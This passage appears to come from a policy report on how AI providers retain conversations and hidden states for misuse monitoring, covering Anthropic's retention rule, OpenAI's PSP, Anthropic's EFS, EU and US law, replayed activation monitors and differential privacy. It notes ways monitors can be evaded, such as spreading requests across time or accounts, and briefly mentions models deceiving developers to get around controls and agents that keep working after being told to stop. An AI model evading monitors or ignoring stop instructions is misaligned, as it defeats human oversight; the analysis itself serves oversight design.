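On the other hand, the calculation requires only a few bytes per account to store a running total. The case for keeping text is stronger when requests are suspicious only in combination. One account might ask for a script that copies files from a shared drive, another for help compressing a large archive, and a third for a stern letter demanding payment from a company. Each request is ordinary and would barely change a running total. If all three name the same company, they look like preparations for extortion, but the monitor has to compare their contents to detect this. Stored text also lets a provider search the past month for earlier uses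 of a newly discovered kind of attack. Scores computed at the time might not help, because nobody knew what to look for.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) argues that analysing each interaction separately and discarding it at once is insufficient, because the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. It also mentions attackers who use credentials stolen from a business customer. Their requests may look harmless individually and stand out only when compared with the account's normal traffic.

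The argument shows that a monitor needs some memory, but not how much. If the attacker in the calculation spreads the 20 requests evenly over 60 days, a 30-day window contains only about ten of them and the probability falls to about 1%. Any fixed window has this weakness, although forcing attackers to work slowly has some value. In its announcement, Anthropic refers to storing data for "a meaningful period of time" but does not explain why 30 days is better than 10 or 90, or say how many attacks it caught only because it had kept the data. A controller relying on legitimate interests under the GDPR would need that kind of evidence to defend the period. OpenAI also disputes that providers need to retain the data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the company is testing a way to find patterns across related interactions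 while preserving ZDR.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

The rule took effect on 9 June 2026 for Anthropic's "Mythos-class" models. At the time these were Claude Mythos 5, available only to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, a general release of the same model with additional safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations the company already kept, but it affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), whether they bought access from Anthropic directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's agent platform also had to turn on retention, but their data stayed in Amazon's or Google's cloud.

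As first issued, the policy let Anthropic's employees see a conversation only if its systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers could then read it, using tools that prevented copying and downloading. A log they could not alter recorded each visit. Anthropic deleted the data automatically after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required Anthropic to keep it.

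The wording has since become looser. The version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* in force in December 2026 gives a flag for "potential harm" as an example of when human review can occur, dropping the word "serious", and no longer mentions tools that prevent copying. The exception to deletion required an investigation in the June text, but now covers anything the automated systems have flagged. That can include many harmless messages, because probes and other classifiers often flag them. Babu (2026) reports in *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention* that Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for up to two years if its classifiers flag them as violating its usage policy. The person who asks how many tablets would be dangerous could therefore have that question kept for up to two years.

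Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes 30 days as a minimum, which adds uncertainty about how long the data is kept. Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, a controller has to justify the longest time it keeps data, so a customer would want the contract to state a maximum. The page lists six models under the rule, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic added on 9 November. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the rule remains the default, although some customers have a temporary exemption, and that an alternative that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud entered public beta on 24 November.

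The published rule covers prompts and outputs and does not mention hidden states or key-value caches. Anthropic retains data so it can compare what users asked for with what they received, which does not require keeping hidden states or caches.

### What the law requires operators to record

Operators sometimes cite legal duties as a reason to keep detailed records. The EU AI Act comes closest to imposing such a duty, but only for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* reproduces the basic rule that these systems must be technically capable of recording events automatically over their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three purposes the recorded events must serve: helping to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and allowing the organisation using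 the system to monitor its operation.

A log of events need not contain the full content of each request. If the clinic's app were a high-risk system, a sensible log entry might contain the time, the model version, the probe's score and a note that a doctor had overruled the advice. The Act prescribes minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the input data that led to a match. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished compliance guide, presents these minimum contents as applying to high-risk systems in general. An operator who followed the guide would store input data that the Act does not require.

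Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, which is longer than Anthropic's 30 days. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows that the minimum does not apply where other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets a similar minimum for organisations that use high-risk systems. A clinic would do better to leave patients' full messages out of these logs, because it would otherwise have to keep them for six months or argue that the GDPR required earlier deletion.

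None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III. These include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The clinic's app would probably fall in this second group if it counted as a medical device that needed outside certification. A general-purpose chatbot does not become high-risk merely because users ask it about their symptoms.

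Article 72 also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. It appears to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date, but it has little practical effect until the requirements that providers must check come into force. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) points out that the article leaves the design of the monitoring open. The paper studies software that ranks job applicants, where checking for discrimination requires data such as ethnicity or health. On the paper's reading, the Act expressly allows the use of such data to detect bias only during development, so the duty to monitor a system in use gives providers no general permission to keep sensitive records, and they must find an exception in the GDPR.

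The same study describes a way to monitor without giving those records to the employer. Applicants give their data to an independent third party, which computes fairness statistics with the employer using multi-party computation, a cryptographic method in which neither sees the other's inputs. The researchers tested the method with one of Europe's leading employment platforms. It is better suited to questions that the parties can specify in advance, such as whether women receive fewer interviews, than to an open-ended search for unknown attacks.

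American law gives AI developers an indirect reason to keep evidence. Under California's SB 53, developers of frontier AI must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description in plain language. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

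Neither law requires developers to keep prompts, outputs or internal states for a set period, though a developer that has deleted everything may struggle to work out what happened in an incident, and New York's short deadline leaves little time to do so. Internal states could be most useful for one type of incident in SB 53, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The model's text might look innocent even when a probe on its hidden states indicates deception. But this would justify keeping only evidence from suspected incidents, a tiny fraction of a provider's traffic.

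### Recomputing states from text

A provider with a good reason to keep the text still needs a separate reason to keep the states, because it can recompute them by running the same tokens through the same model. The text of 10,000 messages like the patient's takes up only about 160 MB, and the provider can recompute the states for just the messages investigators want to examine.

The rerun is also faster than the original conversation, because the model wrote its reply one token at a time but can process the finished conversation in parallel. But the provider needs an exact record, including its own hidden instructions to the model, the results of any web searches, any reasoning the model wrote before answering, and the model version.

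Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) used this method themselves in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* Their monitors read a conversation's key-value cache, which they rebuilt for convenience by replaying the exact tokens of the prompt and answer. These monitors performed almost identically to monitors trained on the live cache.

Their main experiment, published in October, tested how much worse a monitor performs when the replay is not exact. They gave four open models, with 12 to 32 billion parameters, stories from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model answered once without a hint and once with a hint from the user about the preferred answer. The monitor had to detect from the second run whether the hint had changed the answer. The researchers trained separate monitors on the original run and on altered versions of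 it. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

| What the monitor had | AUROC, range over four models |
|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Same text, packed into a single message | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Same conversation, with an added system instruction | 0.95 to 0.97 |
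| Reworded text | 0.87 to 0.91 |
| Only the margin between the two possible answers | 0.92 to 0.96 |

The original run was consistently best, but it beat the strongest altered version by at most 0.014. The same was true in a second task involving malicious instructions to a coding agent. Oldfield and colleagues found a larger advantage in cases where rewording the story changed whether the hint had affected the answer. A safety team may care most about these cases, because the model's behaviour is least predictable from the text. An exact replay should preserve this larger advantage too, so the advantage is a reason to keep accurate text rather than the states.

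Rewording caused a much larger drop, between 0.07 and 0.10. This weakens the case for protecting users by storing a paraphrase of each message and recomputing the states from it later. The last row of the table is more encouraging for minimal retention. The margin is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers, a single number from the original run. It did better than a whole reworded conversation in all four models, by 0.02 to 0.08. But it was much less reliable in the cases where rewording mattered, with a drop of up to 0.275.

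These results come from questions with two possible one-word answers, asked with the models' written reasoning turned off. The study did not test misuse spread over several sessions, so it does not establish how long a provider should keep the text.

Replay sometimes fails. A provider that retires a model and destroys the weights can no longer recompute its states. Researchers sometimes add a vector to a model's hidden states during a run to change its behaviour, and the text alone does not record this. Small rounding differences can also move a borderline score across the threshold, so a provider that expects a user to contest an alert should keep the original score. These cases justify keeping particular records, but not a general archive of states. The usual reason for such an archive is that researchers find it convenient to have the files ready.

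### Why regulated customers objected

Babu, citing The Verge, reports that by 10 June, a day after Anthropic's rule took effect, Microsoft had restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the policy. Customers could also buy the model through Microsoft's cloud. GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, left the model off by default for business users of its coding assistant and treated an administrator's decision to enable it as acknowledgement of the retention requirement.

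Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* objected that the rule overrode companies' existing ZDR agreements and allowed no opt-out. Customers could avoid the rule by using a different model, since GitHub's other Claude models remained under ZDR. But a company that had built its compliance procedures around ZDR had to choose between those procedures and the best available model.

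Anthropic conceded in its September announcement that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the rule difficult. A company that lets another firm hold its data may have to notify its own customers and revise their contracts. Strict rules govern who may read some material, such as privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. A law firm may be unable to show a client's file even to a trustworthy Anthropic reviewer. Better access controls don't solve this problem, because the customer objects to any access by an outside reviewer, even one who follows every rule.

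### When a court wants the logs

A court order can also override a promise to delete data. In December 2023, the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in a federal court in New York. The Times and other publishers wanted to examine ChatGPT's replies for copies of their articles and feared that OpenAI was deleting the evidence. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection on 26 June.

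On 9 October, Judge Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved and continue preserving data from accounts that the publishers had flagged. The order had suspended OpenAI's ordinary deletion policy for most consumer chats for more than four months. It had not affected ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention.

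On 7 November 2025, Judge Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations from its ordinary logs, with identifying details removed. Judge Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order existed, and the users had no part in the lawsuit.

Opponents of retention can argue that the case shows a provider cannot guarantee a 30-day limit, and Anthropic's rule makes an exception for legal requirements. Supporters can answer that courts also demand records from banks and hospitals, yet nobody concludes that they should keep none. The comparison is limited, because a bank needs its records to run an account, whereas a chatbot can answer a question without keeping the conversation for a month.

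A court can sometimes order a company to preserve data that it would otherwise delete quickly. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ordered the file-sharing site TorrentSpy to preserve server data that it held only briefly in memory. An AI provider could argue that saving every hidden state would be far more burdensome because the files are so large, but it could not argue this about states it had already chosen to store. If it had deleted the text and kept the states, the other side in a lawsuit could ask for both the states and the model needed to turn them back into words.

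## The view that providers can monitor without holding the data

The API customers who were not covered by the preservation order against OpenAI had zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI and Anthropic maintain that a provider can honor ZDR and still look for misuse across many requests. In their designs, the customer stores the conversations and the provider's software reads them there.

### What zero data retention leaves out

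By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to detect abuse, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs can contain prompts, replies, and "metadata derived from that customer content", such as classifier outputs. A second type of record, which OpenAI calls application state, holds the data a feature needs to work, such as a conversation the customer wants to resume.

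Approved customers can choose zero data retention (ZDR), which keeps their content out of the abuse logs and turns off the storage of replies. The exclusion refers to content, so it does not clearly cover classifier outputs. Anthropic states explicitly that it still keeps safety classifier results under ZDR agreements to enforce its usage policy. If a classifier flags a patient's question about a dangerous number of tablets, the provider may delete the question and keep the flag.

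ZDR also covers only some features. If the clinic uploads a patient's file to OpenAI's file service, OpenAI keeps it until the clinic deletes it or an expiry date passes. OpenAI also scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any that its classifier flags for manual review, because US law requires it to report apparent cases. This exception could affect a clinic that accepts photographs of children's rashes, since a classifier can mistake a medical picture for abuse.

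The most important exception for internal states is prompt caching, the reuse of key-value caches between requests. OpenAI may keep these caches, which it calls "key/value tensors", encrypted in local storage on its GPU machines for up to 24 hours, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). This is a documented case of a provider retaining internal states after answering a request.

Customers have little control over the 24 hours. With GPT-5.5, a request to keep the cache only in memory returns an error. From GPT-5.6 onwards, customers can set a minimum cache lifetime, but this does not change the maximum. In regions where OpenAI stores data but does not run its models, such as the United Kingdom and Canada, extended caching may require OpenAI to store customer content temporarily outside the region. The French clinic could avoid this problem because OpenAI runs models in its European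 region.

Encryption protects the cache from someone who steals a disk, but OpenAI has to decrypt the cache to use it and has the model's weights. By Nikolaou and colleagues' reasoning, OpenAI is therefore storing the prompt for up to a day. OpenAI's own wording supports this conclusion. The company promises that ZDR-eligible endpoints retain no customer content for application state "subject to the limitations below", and the cache is one of those limitations.

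Anthropic sets a different limit. According to its *API and data retention*, the older form of its ZDR means that it does not store prompts or replies "at rest" after responding. It lists prompt caching as fully compatible with ZDR because it holds key-value caches only in memory and deletes them promptly when they expire. Yet it lists message threads as incompatible, although they also stay in memory, encrypted, and disappear within an hour of their last use. The most obvious difference is that a thread contains the conversation as text, while a cache contains the states computed from it. If states are "the prompt in disguise", treating the two differently is hard to defend. Still, a short stay in memory exposes the patient much less than a day in storage.

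### Two million bait prompts

Customers normally cannot check whether a provider has deleted their data. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how Moore's team at the cybersecurity company Dragos tested this by planting canary tokens, fake secrets that reveal when someone uses them, in two million AI prompts. The team found that three providers had been breached, prompts had been stolen, and zero-data-retention (ZDR) settings had been ignored.

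Many requests to an AI model do not go straight to the company that runs it. A router forwards them, sometimes to a marketplace where the cheapest seller gets the job, and every company along the way can read the whole prompt. A test that ran from July to November 2026 looked for leaks on about 2,000 routes (McDaniel 2026, *Dragos Canary Study*). The bait was Amazon cloud keys, host names, web addresses and passwords that existed nowhere else (Cornelißen 2026, *Dragos*). Each secret appeared in exactly one request, so any later use of it showed which route had leaked it.

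None of the three breached providers knew about the intruders until Dragos told them, and the earliest break-in dated from mid-July. According to McDaniel, a couple of hundred stolen cloud keys were used to make tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's systems, some within hours. One AI lab retrieved links from about two-thirds of the prompts flagged for zero data retention (ZDR). On 22 November, OpenRouter, a routing service, removed three providers and took 125 endpoints off its list of ZDR-eligible endpoints. It said it had not been compromised itself.

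Dragos tested a promise made by a flag on an individual request, which often passed through several companies. That is a weaker commitment than a contract between the clinic and the company that runs the model, so the results are little evidence of how well OpenAI or Anthropic keeps its promises to direct customers. The results may also understate how much other companies keep. Bait detects only the use of data, so a company that stored every prompt but never opened a link or tried a key would have appeared to have deleted them all. But McDaniel reports that scrapers returned to some links two or three days after the request, so somebody had kept at least the links for that long.

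The routes are a legal problem for a European customer even if nothing is stolen, because the controller must authorise each additional processor. One router in the study forwarded traffic to an undisclosed marketplace, and several hundred routes ran through a system nobody could identify. A clinic that used such a route could not bind the recipients by contract or tell patients who had received their data.

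### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing (PSP). OpenAI's existing checks for zero-data-retention customers cover each interaction separately, and PSP adds a check across related interactions.

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Either conversation on its own could be ordinary research.

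Under PSP with ZDR, the first conversation goes through the usual checks, and a copy goes into encrypted storage that the customer controls. After the second conversation, an automated system reads the two together. If it concludes that the user is preparing an attack, it sends the customer a full alert and sends OpenAI only the alert's category and severity, such as "cyberattack, high". OpenAI uses this to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff cannot open the conversations. The customer's own staff investigate, and if they think the alert is mistaken, they can show OpenAI the relevant text. OpenAI also wants the system to catch AI agents that keep working after the user has told them to stop.

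PSP is for eligible business and API customers, and Axios reports that it does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans. Neither PSP nor ZDR applies when a Californian types a medical question into consumer ChatGPT.

In August, OpenAI also described a version in which it would host the storage and the customer would control the keys. Its current documentation includes an option called Private Retention with PSP. OpenAI reserves the right to tell a ZDR customer in writing that particular models are no longer available to it under ZDR. It then keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and no person reviews them unless the law requires it. The logs may include flagged content and a sample of other requests. The entry does not specify who holds the keys, and refers customers to an appendix of OpenAI's technical white paper on PSP.

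Another option, Safety Retention, lets OpenAI keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and lets its staff read that content. The rest of the customer's content is unaffected. OpenAI can impose this option on a customer, again with written notice, if doing so is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for a particular model. This is sensible for safety, because a provider that suspects serious misuse needs some way to investigate. But a clinic that has told its patients that the AI company keeps none of their data would have to correct that statement before the change took effect.

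### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September as an alternative to its 30-day retention rule, and opened a public beta in November. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, eight members of a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest American banks worked with Anthropic on the design, defining who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can access, and when a person may look at the data.

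EFS has three parts that customers can turn on separately: storage in their own cloud account, encryption with their own keys, and review without Anthropic staff. With all three on, the prompt and Claude's reply go to the customer's storage as what Anthropic calls "Sealed Safety Data". Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.

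Automated systems then analyse what Anthropic calls a rolling window of traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone is using stolen credentials. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can collect from its storage or through an API. The case contains no prompts or replies, so the team has to open the stored conversations itself to find out what happened.

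Pogorelec cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations as an example of what single-request checks can miss. In the operation, which Anthropic described in a threat report published in September, an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

A model's provider does not always run the monitoring. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. Anthropic names the cloud company as the data processor for these services and itself as the processor for its own API. A clinic therefore needs to check its contract with whichever company reads the stored messages.

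Under this form of ZDR, customers cannot use Anthropic's hosted agents or submit new jobs to its batch service, which normally keeps data for 29 days. They also pay their cloud company for storage and for the traffic when the monitor reads the data. For text, this costs almost nothing. The 10,000 patient messages a month come to about 160 MB, so at Ray and colleagues' nine cents a gigabyte, reading them all once would cost under two cents. One layer of hidden states for the same messages would take up 340 GB, and each reading would cost about $31. Neither company's announcement mentions storing hidden states.

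Anthropic's documentation says the company may keep flagged prompts and replies for up to two years "even with ZDR or HIPAA arrangements in place" (HIPAA is the main American law on health privacy). This seems to conflict with Pogorelec's description of EFS, in which the customer has the only copy. The warning may apply only to the older form of ZDR, but it appears under a heading that refers to retention regardless of arrangement, so a customer should ask for a contract that specifies whether Anthropic may keep flagged data under EFS.

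| | PSP with ZDR | Private Retention with PSP | Safety Retention | EFS, all parts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic or cloud company |
| Where content sits | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's infrastructure | With OpenAI, if flagged | Customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Customer | Not specified | OpenAI can read the content | Customer |
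| What the automated system reads | Related interactions | Flagged content and a sample of requests | Requests, to flag possible violations | A rolling window of traffic |
| What the provider's staff can see | Category and severity | No content, unless the law requires it | Flagged content | No content |
| Who investigates | Customer | Customer, from its own records | OpenAI | Customer |

### What the monitor may miss

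Customer storage works best when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank's stolen credentials, the bank wants to catch the thief and has good reason to keep thorough logs. If the customer is the attacker, it would be investigating itself. It could ignore the alerts or try to delete the logs before the monitor reads them. The provider can cut off a customer whose storage stops working, but the provider would not have the evidence afterwards. OpenAI has an advantage because it receives a category and severity even if the customer does nothing. Anthropic says that flags go directly to customers, but it does not explain in its announcement what it learns from a Safety Case.

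Attacks spread over several customers are also harder to detect when each customer's data is stored separately. In the earlier calculation, 20 suspicious requests raised the probability of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to about 91%. If the attacker instead sent two requests through accounts stolen from each of ten customers, a monitor that examined each customer's storage separately would reach a probability of only about 1 in 25,000. A provider with all the text in one place might notice that the requests name the same target. Both companies say that misuse can be spread across accounts, but neither explains in its announcement how the monitor connects accounts belonging to customers with separate storage and keys. The monitor could compare alerts, but two requests from one customer may not be enough to trigger one.

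Monitoring also depends on how long the data is kept. The Stack reports that EFS customers store the data under their own retention policies. Unless Anthropic sets a minimum, a customer could delete everything after a week, which would leave the monitor much less data than Anthropic's 30-day retention period would.

OpenAI also cannot use an alert marked "cyberattack, high" to tell the security consultant from the attacker. The consultant can explain the alert by sharing the conversations, and will probably do so if the alternative is losing access to the model. Sharing is formally voluntary, but customers could face considerable pressure to agree. If a clinic shared a patient's messages to keep its account, it would be disclosing health data and would need an exception under Article 9.

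Both systems also depend on software that reads unencrypted text. The customer may hold the keys, but the monitor has to be able to use them. If the monitor has standing access to hundreds of companies' storage, someone who takes control of it could read from all of them. Customers therefore need some assurance that the provider cannot quietly change what the software does. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team working on this infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and trusted hardware can give stronger guarantees than policies alone. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved difficulties. Updates are difficult because a provider must be able to improve its monitor, but any change could also widen what the monitor sends out.

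### Custody and legal responsibility

The GDPR still applies to the provider after the conversations move to the clinic's storage. When Anthropic's software reads a patient's message in the clinic's cloud account, Anthropic is processing health data, just as it was when Claude wrote the reply.

A provider can be a controller even if its staff cannot access the data. In *Fashion ID*, the Court of Justice repeated that companies can be jointly responsible for processing even if one of them has no access to the data. OpenAI designs PSP, decides which patterns are suspicious and uses the signals to enforce its own policies. Javadi and colleagues would treat a provider as a controller for monitoring that looks much like this.

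Anthropic has a better argument that it acts for the customer, because EFS sends its findings to the customer's security team, which then handles them. A bank could reasonably regard this as its own insider-threat monitoring, done with Anthropic's software. The argument is weaker if the customer must accept the monitoring to use the model without ordinary retention, and if Anthropic alone chooses what to look for. Anthropic and the customer might then be joint controllers, and Article 26 would require them to agree who does what and tell patients the essence of the agreement.

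Both PSP and EFS give the customer more work. With ordinary ZDR, the clinic could send a message, show the patient the reply and keep nothing unless its medical records required it. With PSP or EFS, it has to store a copy for the monitor. According to Anthropic's documentation, "not stored" under EFS means not stored by Anthropic. The clinic may therefore hold a patient's message that it would not otherwise have kept, and it must secure the message, set a retention period and include it in its impact assessment. In a lawsuit, the other side could demand the message from the clinic instead of the provider.

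The clinic also has to answer the patient's requests. Access requests become easier to answer, since the clinic holds readable text and knows who wrote it. Erasure requests are harder when the monitor still uses the message, because the clinic has to decide whether it needs the message for security and may know little about how the monitor works. In California, the airline from the earlier example would have to search the new storage when a passenger asked for deletion, and list that storage in the inventory for its cybersecurity audit.

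Someone at the clinic must also review the alerts. A clinic with six doctors probably does not employ people trained and cleared for such work, as banks do, and its staff could end up reading patients' conversations to decide whether a pattern defined by an American company is dangerous. The clinic could hire an outside security firm, but that would add another processor with access to health data.

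Customer storage helps with the rules on location. The French clinic can choose a certified health-data host in the EEA and avoid keeping a long-term archive in the United States. However, if monitoring software running in Virginia reads the files, the clinic is still transferring personal data. Alerts may also be sent elsewhere, separately from the files. OpenAI's regional storage covers customer content but not necessarily metadata without such content, and an alert's category and severity could well count as such metadata. Whether the clinic may let alerts leave the EEA depends partly on whether they are personal data.

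## Whether differential privacy can protect monitored states

Having the customer store conversations changes who can read them, but anyone who breaks into the storage can still read everything. A provider could instead alter the records, for example by adding random noise to hidden states before saving or exporting them. A little noise is not enough, since SIPIT can still recover the exact text when the errors are small. Differential privacy is a mathematical method for working out how much noise is enough. It works well for statistics about thousands of users, but monitoring usually requires records about one user, where it works badly.

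### The guarantee

The standard definition, as Liu, Cohen and colleagues give it in *Urania* (2025), a Google paper on summarising chatbot conversations, compares two collections of data, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A program M with some randomness in its output is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

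Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less one record can affect the output. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65. If a result would appear 1% of the time without the patient's record, it can appear at most 1.65% of the time with it, so seeing the result reveals little about the patient. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which this limit fails. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure.

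Later processing of the output can't weaken the differential privacy guarantee, so the guarantee holds against attackers who have the model's weights and against future inversion methods. A provider whose case for anonymity depends on keeping the weights secret can't offer the same guarantee.

Repeated releases weaken differential privacy because their ε values add up. If a patient's app sends one noised record per message at ε = 0.5, the total after 20 messages is 10, which allows the probability of a given output to differ by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000, depending on the patient's data.

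### Sensitivity, clipping and noise

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, Δ, which is the most that one person's data can change the result. If the result is the number of users a monitor has flagged, Δ is 1, because adding or removing one user changes that number by at most 1.

The Laplace mechanism adds noise z with a probability proportional to e^(−|z|/b), where the scale b is Δ/ε. Moving the true answer by Δ then changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The Gaussian mechanism draws the noise from a bell curve instead. The classical formula for its standard deviation, valid for ε below 1, is

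σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

The Laplace and Gaussian mechanisms use different measures of Δ when the result is a list of numbers. Laplace noise depends on the sum of the sizes of the changes in all the numbers, while Gaussian noise depends on the straight-line distance between the two lists. For long lists such as hidden states, the distance can be far smaller than the sum.

Hidden states have no fixed maximum size, so their sensitivity has no built-in limit. Clipping imposes one by shrinking any vector longer than a chosen length C to length C, without changing its direction.

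The protection also depends on who adds the noise. Under local differential privacy, each person's device adds noise to that person's record before anyone else receives it. Under central differential privacy, a trusted party collects the accurate records and adds noise once, to their total. The local version protects people from the provider as well as from outsiders, but it needs far more noise.

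### One hidden state compared with 10,000 users

Suppose the patient's device clips a hidden state to length 1 and adds Gaussian noise before sending it. Under local privacy, the result must look almost the same whatever the patient wrote. Two vectors of length 1 that point in opposite directions are 2 apart, so Δ is 2. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001,

σ = 2 × √(2 ln 125,000) / 0.5 ≈ 19.4

Each of the 4,096 numbers in the state therefore receives noise of about 19, while the number itself is at most 1 and typically about 0.016. The noise vector is more than 1,200 times as long as the state vector. A linear probe with weights of length 1 would score the clean state between −1 and 1, and the noise would shift that score by about 19. Raising the clipping limit would not help, because the noise would grow in proportion. Laplace noise would be worse, with a scale of 256 for each number.

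The noise in this calculation also protects only one token. Protecting all 4,112 tokens of the patient's message together, at the same ε, would require about 64 times as much noise per number.

Suppose the provider wants to publish how many of 10,000 users its monitor flagged last month. The sensitivity is 1, so at ε = 0.5 the Laplace noise has a scale of 2. If the true number is 300, the published number will fall between 294 and 306 about 95% of the time, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose. If each user's device instead randomised its own yes-or-no answer at the same ε, it would report the true answer only 62% of the time, and the estimated total would typically be off by about 200.

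Averages of hidden states also work under central privacy. If the provider adds up one clipped state from each of 10,000 patients, adds the same Gaussian noise once and divides by 10,000, the noise falls to about 0.002 per number. The noise vector has a length of about 0.12, while the average state has a length of up to 1. Developers can build a linear probe from the difference between the average state for harmful requests and the average for harmless ones. They could keep these averages and delete the individual states, which would leave less doubt about what the probe's weights reveal if someone later requested erasure. But accurate averages require many examples. If a new kind of attack has produced only 50 requests, the noise in their average is about 25 times as long as the longest possible average state.

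### Why a private alert misses most misuse

An alert is meant to single out one user, which is what differential privacy is designed to prevent. Let x be a harmful message, x′ a harmless one, and E the set of noised records that make the monitor raise an alert. Under pure local privacy, the definition gives

Pr[alert for x] ≤ e^ε × Pr[alert for x′]

This holds for every pair of messages, so it also holds for the averages over all harmful and all harmless messages:

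true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

If a provider wants to catch 90% of harmful messages and flag only 0.1% of harmless ones, e^ε must be at least 900, so ε must be at least about 6.8. The table gives the highest possible detection rate at the same false-positive rate for other values of ε.

| ε | e^ε | Most harmful messages the monitor can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
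| 3 | 20 | 2% |
| 5 | 148 | 15% |
| 6.8 | 900 | 90% |

A better probe cannot exceed these limits, because the noise has removed the information the probe would need. Any practical method of adding noise may do worse than these limits.

An ε of 6.8 would not be enough to detect rare misuse either. In the earlier example, one account in 100,000 belonged to an attacker. At that ε, an alert can multiply the odds by at most about 900, which raises the probability to only about 1%. For a single record to raise it to 50%, ε would have to be at least 11.5. For a user's noised records to provide as much evidence as the 20 requests in that example, their total ε would have to be at least 13.9.

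The provider can avoid the limit by running its probe on the accurate state in memory and sending an ordinary alert. It could then use differential privacy only for its statistics. Differential privacy would not protect the alert, and the provider would have to justify it under the ordinary rules on personal data.

### Tests of weaker protections

A provider might add less noise than the theory requires and hope that it still stops inversion in practice. Dong and colleagues tested this on states from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, using messages about mental health. The model was split between the user's device, which altered the states before sending them, and a server, which tried to invert them with a trained translator. They measured the damage to the model by its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

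Four defences were tried. Quantisation stores the model's weights with fewer bits, which slightly changes the states. Dropout sets a random share of the numbers in each state to zero and scales up the rest. Noisy embeddings add Gaussian noise to the input before the first layer. The last defence clips the states and adds Laplace noise.

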